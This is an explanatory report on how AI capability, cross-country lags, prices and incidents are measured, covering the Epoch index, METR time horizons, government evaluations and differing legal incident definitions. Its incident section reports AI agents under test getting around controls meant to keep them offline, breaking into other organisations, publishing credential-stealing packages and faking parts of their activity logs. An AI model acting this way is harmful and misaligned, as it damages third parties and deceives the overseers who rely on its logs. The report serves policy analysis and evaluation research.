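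An index of this kind can show how far one country is behind another, which raw scores can't. Kimi K3 had the highest score of any Chinese model in the September data. The best American model had passed that score in March, four months before Kimi K3 came out. Given the error range of Kimi K3's score, the lag could be anywhere from about three to seven months, and the American models' scores are uncertain too. The true lag may also be longer than the estimate, because many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of such models optimise harder for benchmarks.

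*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the index to check how up to date academic research on AI is. The median paper tested models about 10 points behind the best one available, or roughly nine months at the recent pace of progress. Most papers didn't state when they ran their tests, so *Frontier Lag* often uses an estimated date. Among 746 papers that did state the date, the median gap was only 3.5 points.

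Scores can change after publication. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so adding a benchmark can slightly change the score of a model that nobody has retested. The website Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, now puts the frontier at 174 and GPT-4 at 122, down from 126 for GPT-4 in the September data. Epoch AI may have revised GPT-4's score, or Globaia may have used a later version of GPT-4, which scored 122 in September. Comparing the new frontier score with GPT-4's September score could misstate progress by four points. National accountants avoid this problem by revising the whole series and dating each edition.

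Two organisations can also use the same formula and get scores that aren't comparable. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of unofficial notes on Anthropic's documentation, too few results link the internal benchmarks to public ones to compare Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch AI's. Government institutes that kept their tests secret from each other would have the same problem unless they shared some benchmarks or tested some of the same models.

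### How school tests handle the links

The OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which has tested 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science since 2000, also uses item response theory. The OECD keeps some questions secret and repeats them in later rounds. Statisticians use the answers to place the new results on the old scale.

The repeated questions are only a sample, and a different selection would have placed the new results slightly higher or lower. The OECD therefore publishes a link error, an estimate of how far the whole scale may have shifted. For reading, the link error between the 2015 and 2018 rounds was 3.93 points, on a scale where students' scores have a standard deviation of about 100.

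Suppose a country's average reading score rose from 500 to 507 between those rounds, with a standard error of 2.5 points in each. Without the link error, the standard error of the change is √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5, and the 95% margin is about 6.9 points, so the rise would barely be statistically significant. With the link error, the standard error is √(2.5² + 2.5² + 3.93²) ≈ 5.3 and the margin is about 10.4, so the country couldn't be confident that its students had improved. The link error doesn't affect comparisons between countries in the same round, because a shift in the scale affects all their scores equally.

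Epoch AI's error ranges, by contrast, measure how certain a model's position is given the benchmarks in the index. They don't cover how the scale might differ with other benchmarks. The links between tests are also weaker than PISA's, because the OECD decides which students take which questions and under what conditions, whereas Epoch AI has to combine many scores from evaluators who use different procedures. Many AI benchmarks are also public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data.

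### A price index that depends on the links

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows how much weak links can matter. It applies the methods of official price indices to AI services that companies sell by the token, a fragment of text.

Price statisticians usually follow the price of the same product over time. This matched-model method works badly for AI because developers rarely cut the price of an old model, and instead release a better one at a similar price. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens in January, and a much better model, which would have cost $20 in January, comes out in June for $10. If the old model still costs $10, a matched-model index shows no change, even though a customer who needs the better model now pays half as much.

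A hedonic index tries to correct for this by estimating how price depends on quality, then measuring how the price of a given quality changes. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell by about 7% a year when measured by matched-model methods, and by about 40% a year on the main hedonic index (95% range roughly 10% to 59%). Half of the hedonic index's fall came in February and September 2025, when important new models went on sale. The index showed no clear fall in 2026.

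The choice of method would matter for national accounts. If a country's spending on AI services grew by 50% in a year, statisticians using the 7% fall in prices would conclude that the country had bought about 61% more, while those using the 40% fall would conclude that it had bought 150% more.

Zhu's capability scale depends on ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Zhu could test nine of them, and on six, models from different periods performed differently than their other scores predicted, which is consistent with questions leaking into training data. Removing these six barely changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998) but greatly changed the price index. Under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, the estimated annual fall in prices shrank by 0.40 and 0.51 in logarithms, compared with a main estimate of 0.51, or a 40% annual fall. Under the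 third, the change was smaller and might have been zero.

A ranking depends only on the order of the models, but price indexes, growth rates and estimates of how far one country trails another depend on the distances between them. A statistical office therefore can't defend those figures by showing that its ranking is robust. It should publish results with suspect benchmarks removed, which would give some indication of the uncertainty that PISA reports as link error.

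Zhu's index has other limits. It uses list prices, so it misses discounts for large customers. Newer models often use more tokens to complete a task, and Zhu found no firm evidence that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen. The data on token use came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they don't establish that the price had stayed the same either.

### Measuring capability in human time

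Few people know what a score of 162 means. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, created a measure in a more familiar unit, time. It hired software engineers to complete tasks and recorded how long they took, then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human. GPT-4's is about four minutes. METR doesn't count how long the model itself takes.

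Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. METR had assumed that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that METR's assumption was close to correct for most task lengths, but that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

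The revised curve predicted results better than METR's on tasks held back from the calculation. It mainly changes the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and makes little difference for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they calculated each model's ability without converting it into minutes, the rescaled results almost exactly matched METR's published values. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good scale of software ability whose labels in minutes are sometimes misleading.

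METR has also run out of tasks for measuring the time horizon. Its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and it stopped updating the chart after adding Claude Mythos in May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks, if someone can produce them, might contain another flat stretch. The method may not apply at all to other kinds of work. When METR tried it on understanding videos, the time people needed did little to predict whether a model would succeed.

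The Epoch index and the time horizon mostly agree, but they give very different impressions of progress because the index rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would mean about a sevenfold yearly increase in the time horizon. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, calls the two charts essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, and argues that neither really measures capability.

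Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on its scale should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this equivalence results from the formula it chose. A different formula, with the top half of the scale stretched and each benchmark's curve adjusted to match, would predict the same scores but make progress seem to be speeding up. Claims that AI is accelerating are therefore safest when several measures with different scales support them.

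### The OECD's five levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rely on expert judgement instead. They cover nine abilities: vision, handling objects, robotic intelligence, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking (grouped with metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking) and memory (grouped with knowledge and learning).

Each ability has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and at level 5 AI reproduces every aspect of the human ability. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists built the scales, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. They used benchmarks and competitions where these existed and their own judgement elsewhere. AI must perform robustly and reliably at a level to earn it.

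These levels are much easier to explain to a minister than a benchmark score, and they cover abilities, such as social interaction, for which good benchmarks are scarce. But they are coarse, and different panels might disagree about what counts as reliable. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The ratings describe the state of the art worldwide, so they can't be used to compare one country's models with another's.

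The ratings are also old. The experts fixed them in November 2024, and the OECD published them on 3 June 2025, with language at level 3 and social interaction at level 2. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* acknowledged that the ratings needed to reflect the systems of 2025 and promised an update in early 2026. No revised ratings seem to have appeared, although *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) maps the indicators to occupations.

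When the experts finished, the highest score on the Epoch index was 137. By June 2026 it was 162, an increase larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The OECD's framework gave formal reasoning as an example of where language models were limited, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. We can't work out from a general index which of the nine ratings should change, or by how much, because robots' handling of objects, for instance, may not have improved at the same pace as mathematics. The experts would have to rate each ability again, at least once a year at the recent rate of progress.

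### What one number hides

A single score works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. But Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Two countries with different strengths could therefore have the same score, and adding or removing programming benchmarks could change which ranked higher. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

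Progress is also uneven across tasks. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents had nearly mastered choosing and calling the right tool. They were improving fastest at programming, and office work remained the hardest. Epoch AI cautions in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the acceleration it measured may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check, because developers can more easily train models on problems with verifiable answers.

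Some of this unevenness may come from the scoring. One legal benchmark in the collection has about 60 checks per task, and a model must pass all of them to complete the task. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would complete only about 5% of tasks. At 99%, it would complete about 55%. A small improvement in reliability could therefore look like a large jump in capability, and a model that passes almost every check could still score near zero.

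For regulators, the most important omission is dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* acknowledges that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. A model could therefore become much better at breaking into computer systems with little effect on its score, and a specialised hacking model might score low despite being very dangerous.

Epoch AI therefore publishes a separate cybersecurity index with 34 additional benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* used an index of this kind and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning software weaknesses into working attacks. An early version of that model has a cybersecurity score but no general one. The separate index can't show whether hacking ability is growing faster than general capability over the long run, because Epoch AI scales all its specialised indices to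 rise at the same overall pace as the general one. To find out, evaluators would have to keep a fixed set of cybersecurity tests, hard enough to stay useful for years, and report the results on their own scale.

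## Do different evaluators get the same result from the same model?

Often they don't, even on a fixed set of tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran it on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a score of 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the same model at 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the difference. (UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

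A difference of two or three points between evaluators' scores rarely matters. But CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, software and computing budgets.

### How the set-up changes a score

The prompt is the easiest thing for an evaluator to change. For mathematics problems, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that tells the model to explain its answer, state it exactly and say how confident it is. Scores were 5–10% lower without this prompt. That is a larger difference than the one between GLM-5.2 and the best American model in the comparison, which GLM-5.2 came within about two points of on each of three mathematics benchmarks when given the prompt.

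The number of attempts matters because a model doesn't respond the same way every time. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task. An evaluator who averages over many attempts will report about 20%. One who allows ten attempts and needs only one success will report 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Both figures are correct, but the 89% is more relevant to a hacker who can retry without consequences, and the 20% to a company that wants to leave the model unsupervised.

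When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it completed an attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an evaluator who made a single attempt would have had a 90% chance of concluding that it couldn't do this. An evaluator who made ten attempts would still have had a 35% chance of seeing all of them fail.

Agents also need tools, such as a command line, and a resource limit, usually a maximum number of tokens. A model that runs out of tokens just before finishing a task can get the same score as one that could never have finished it. Evaluators increasingly use another AI model to grade open-ended answers, and its grades may differ from a human's.

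### Ten institutes test together

Government institutes have studied these effects by testing models jointly. They belong to a network whose members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, the month its members met in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation.

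China is not a member of the network. According to *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a statement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, the United States takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". China is unlikely to join on those terms, so the network's methods may become one of two rival standards.

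The network's first exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, command of different languages, and whether it invented facts instead of relying on a supplied text. The institutes reported that small differences in method and the model's settings could affect the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the second exercise, from February 2025. Singapore's institute tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with over 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. An AI model graded the answers, and people from the institutes graded them again. The AI and human grades differed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15% of Telugu ones and 10.6% of Mandarin ones. In one prompt, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and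 wanted to run a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test required and recommended talking to a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

Human graders don't provide a universal standard either. Canada's institute, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to test respect for copyright no longer tested it there. Britain protects work for 70 years after the author's death, so a British grader could reasonably have failed an answer that a Canadian passed.

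Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This was the exercise's most direct comparison between evaluators, but its outcome is not among the report's main findings.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025) stresses that the purpose was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. The half led by Singapore tested two unnamed models in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language involving fraud or leaks of private information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders judged one model's behaviour safe in about 46% of cases and the other's in about 23%.

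Two AI graders did worse in this exercise than the one in the previous exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. For example, when agents started on a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, humans counted this as a failure, but some AI graders passed it because the agent hadn't finished. If a grader disagrees with humans on 25% of tasks, a model that humans pass 46% of the time could get a pass rate anywhere from 21% to 71% from that grader. The AI graders were usually more lenient than humans, so the upper half of that range is more likely, though both were stricter in Mandarin.

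UK AISI led the cybersecurity half. With the EU's AI Office and Australia, it tested two open models on 119 hacking exercises from the benchmarks Cybench and Intercode, normally with ten attempts at each. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, and most changes mattered less than they had expected. Removing either the Python tool or the command-line tools made no significant difference, perhaps because a model can often use one in place of the other. Extra instructions to reason carefully didn't help. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's results but not the other's.

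Doubling the limit on Cybench from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens hardly improved one model's score, even though the model had used up the smaller budget in about 81% of its failed attempts. It was mostly repeating unproductive approaches. Other models do benefit from larger budgets, according to British research that the network cites in its later guidance. A standard that set the same budget for all models would therefore underestimate some of them and waste money on others.

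The exercise's main analysis estimates the effects of tokens, tools, prompts and temperature, but has no term for which institute ran the test. So it can't show whether three institutes using identical settings would get the same score.

### Identical conditions or best performance?

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, which covers automated tests of language models. It advises evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the models they compare, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings that produce the answers, depending on what they want to learn.

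The following invented scores show why the document allows this:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Better prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Model B | 62% | 74% | 74% |

Model A leads model B by 8 points when both get prompt 1, but B leads by 14 when both get prompt 2. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, B leads by 4. An evaluator who gives both models prompt 1 treats them identically, but A may lead only because its developers trained it on similar prompts.

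Trying to get the best performance from each model has its own bias, because the score then depends on the evaluator's effort and skill. An evaluator who spends a week on one model and an afternoon on another will probably underestimate the second. This could easily happen when comparing models from different countries, since evaluators tend to know their own country's models best.

A regulator assessing whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs to know the model's best performance, because attackers will also look for the best prompt. To measure progress over five years, a statistician needs test conditions, or at least the amount of effort, to stay the same. An official series could report both the best score and the score under constant conditions or effort, and the gap between them would show how much of a model's apparent ability depends on elicitation.

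The document recommends that evaluators choose their elicitation prompts on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, because the highest score from fifty prompts is partly luck. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions to choose prompts and 20–30% for the final score. This works well for a large benchmark, but one of CAISI's mathematics tests has only 30 problems. The final score would depend on six to nine of them, and a single lucky answer would raise it by 11 to 17 percentage points.

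Evaluators should also record the settings they tried, the company or server that ran the model, and whether its safeguards were on. But the document sets no standard prompt, token budget or number of attempts. Two institutes could both follow it and publish different scores for the same model, although their records should show why. In this respect it is closer to the rule that statistical offices publish their methods than to the detailed definitions in the SNA.

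It doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret results, so a minister can't use it to judge whether 32% on ExploitBench is alarming. It excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and assessments that need a specialist's judgement. It also doesn't cover how a model tends to behave (as opposed to what it can do), how much it helps a person with a task, or the newer "open-world" evaluations.

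The omission of agents is probably the most serious gap, because many of the most worrying tests, including ExploitBench, require a model to act over many steps. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will focus particularly on agents in its next round of work.

### One government testing another country's models

The most prominent official comparisons between countries come from one of the countries being compared. America's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, according to NIST, and it has done so since 2025. (By late November 2026 CAISI had a new name, given in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but it published these evaluations under the old one.)

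CAISI accesses American models through cloud services, but downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers. To check that it has set them up properly, it tries to reproduce some of the scores their developers reported. It reproduced the scores on two benchmarks for GLM-5.2 and on one for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It generally follows the developer's recommended settings, and in the DeepSeek evaluation it gave all models comparable budgets and agent software. It combines the results on a single scale, much as the Epoch index does.

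American companies gave CAISI versions of their models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. This could favour American models, but it probably made little difference to the hacking results, because GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

| Chinese model | Evaluation published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind the best public American models |
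| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months before it |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026, with UK AISI | 32% on ExploitBench, well below the leading American models |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

CAISI (2026) notes that DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only about two months older, which implies a much shorter lag than 8 months. The choice of benchmarks explains much of the difference between the two estimates. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a secret CAISI test in which models translate programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

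DeepSeek had a reason to publish favorable results, and public benchmark questions may also have leaked into its training data. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick them by result, but this doesn't prove that the list is a fair sample of what AI can do. CAISI also gave each of five subject areas equal weight, and different weights would give a different estimate of the lag.

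The Kimi K3 comparison is harder to check. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on the test, against Kimi K3's 32.2%, but the evaluators didn't name the American models, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wider error range than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

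Evaluators in three countries have assessed GLM-5.3. Its developer, Z.ai, claimed a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI safety institute also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The assessment by the US agency CAISI is consistent with both, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by researchers at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It is encouraging that a Chinese company and two foreign governments reached compatible conclusions, though agreement on a rough doubling is weaker than agreement on a score.

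CAISI is hardly neutral. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" AI, and MeriTalk quotes the US Commerce Secretary saying that CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek demonstrated American dominance. Still, CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese models. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 was probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models.

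Chinese developers don't appear to have published a reply to any of these evaluations. A Chinese institute could rerun the public benchmarks on the Chinese models, which anyone can download, but it couldn't run PortBench or obtain American models with their safeguards switched off.

### Models and questions that stay hidden

Evaluators can only test models they have access to. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations working on cyber defence, because it could build attacks. CAISI's May comparison covered publicly released models, so it left Mythos Preview out. The July report included it, and it scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for the best generally available American model in the report. The American lead over GLM-5.2 was therefore 36 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 19 without it.

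CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and a company may use a model internally for months without telling anyone how capable it is. If firms in two countries finish equally good models on 1 January, and one releases its model at once while the other waits until July, statistics based on public models would show the second country six months behind. A better testing protocol can't correct this. Evaluators also can't estimate how many models they are missing, because they have no equivalent of a chipmaker's sales records.

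When institutes keep test questions secret, outsiders have to trust that the questions are sound and the grading is right. Institutes do this partly to keep the questions out of training data and partly because some would be dangerous to publish. Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold sensitive material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

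Hidden questions also become less secret with use, because an evaluator testing a closed model normally has to send them to servers that somebody else controls. The hidden questions in ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks CAISI uses, are called "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. CAISI's questions leave its servers when it tests American models but not when it tests Chinese ones. There is no sign that an American company has exploited this, but a Chinese critic could fairly raise the issue.

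Institutes that trust each other can share secret test questions, or run each other's tests and compare the scores. The OECD can keep PISA questions secret because the participating countries trust it to run the test. The United States and China have no organisation that they both trust to test AI models in this way, and neither government is likely to give the other its best hacking tests.

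## What counts as an AI incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computer systems. The OECD's incident monitor recorded the Anthropic case as an AI incident, and OpenAI reported its case to the EU. California's emergency office said the OpenAI case didn't meet its threshold for a report. The three bodies used different definitions, so incident counts under one definition can't be compared with counts under another.

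### Five definitions

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's broad definition of an AI incident: an event or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, property, communities, the environment, or rights, including labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD classes near misses as hazards rather than incidents. The definition sets no minimum severity, so an AI system can cause an incident by infringing a photographer's copyright or by derailing a train.

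The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list, but harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. The act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that reads hospital scans. Their providers must report to the national market surveillance authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

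California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

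California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident", according to the law firm O'Melveny. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the final version adopts California's definition instead. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said that companies would have 72 hours to report an incident to the state.

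The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system.

| Definition | Do near misses count? | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | No, they are hazards | Nobody has to | None | The OECD's monitor, which uses press reports |
| EU serious incident, Article 73 | No | Provider of a high-risk system | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National market surveillance authority |
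| EU serious incident, Article 55 | Unclear | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| California critical safety incident | Only deception by a model | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case |
| New York critical safety incident | As in California | Frontier developer | 72 hours | New York state |
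| AI Incident Database | Yes | Anyone who wants to | None | The database's editors |

The OECD and the AI Incident Database publish their entries, but the EU's regulators have no general duty to publish the reports they receive. In California, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) says that from January 2027 the state must give the public an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

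Mandatory reporting is new. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required it for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). A year later, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) listed three American state laws, from California, New York and Illinois (SB 315), which all use the same definition.

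### Agents that broke into other companies

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than it uses on its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they obtained limited private data. An unreleased model was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later.

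Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. For most of each run, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

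Both cases fit the AI Incident Database's definition easily. They probably fit the OECD's as well, but the reasons are less clear than one might expect. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) refers to harm to property, whereas the same entry's list of harm types has only human rights and reputation. (The OECD warns that the monitor's entries don't represent its official views.)

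In the EU, the answer depends on how broadly one reads the AI Act's definition. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and never adapted it when they added rules for models. Only the phrase "serious harm to property" in the definition could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face, and property here seems to mean physical objects. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count. LawAI finds this reading convincing, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts.

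The act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. LawAI argues that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out on 9 July, brought the whole incident within the act, including the unreleased model's part. By that argument, whether the act covers all three of Anthropic's cases could depend on whether they count as one incident. An unreleased research model acted alone in one of them. That case may fall outside the act if it is a separate incident, but the released models could bring it in if all three are a single incident.

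OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an episode in May when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Even a count of one company's incidents under one law therefore depends on how the company's lawyers read the definition.

California's law almost certainly didn't apply. Nobody was injured, so only the category for deception could fit. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all of that category's conditions, and thought that a materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to show. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that some agents faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception easier to show, but not the increased risk. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that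 the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover Anthropic's cases either.

The state's first annual summary could therefore truthfully report no critical safety incidents, even though AI agents broke into at least four organisations that year.

The narrow scope was deliberate. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether an event shows increased risk until somebody has investigated it, and that the purpose of a report is to find out. Their objection seems right because a report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies,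 whether it involved internal use of a model, and a short description.

The definition may soon change. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). LawAI says the order calls for a new definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face attack. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory standards in November. A new definition would still require an amendment to SB 53.

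### A suicide after conversations with a chatbot

Suppose a man dies by suicide after a chatbot has encouraged him over several weeks. Under the OECD's definition, which includes indirect harm, this is an incident if the chatbot contributed to his death. That contribution is hard to establish because suicide usually has several causes. The AI Incident Database would accept the case on an allegation alone. If one country counted such deaths when a family filed a lawsuit and another waited for a court's finding, the first would report more incidents, and years earlier, even if the same number of people had died.

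A death also meets the EU's definition of a serious incident, but there may be no duty to report it. An ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 wouldn't apply. If the man was using a large developer's own chatbot, the developer would probably have to report the death under Article 55. But if he was using a companion app that a start-up had built on the developer's model, the start-up would have no duty under Article 55 because it doesn't provide the model, and the developer might never hear about the death.

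California's definition almost certainly excludes the case. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk, and a chatbot that gives a user terrible advice is not out of its developer's control in the usual sense. Sixty such deaths probably wouldn't qualify either, because they would be separate events rather than a single incident, and because the law's catastrophic risks concern things like weapons and autonomous crimes.

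| Definition | The break-ins of 2026 | The suicide |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Yes, according to its monitor | Yes, if the chatbot contributed |
| EU | Only on the Commission's broader reading | Yes, but possibly with nobody obliged to report it |
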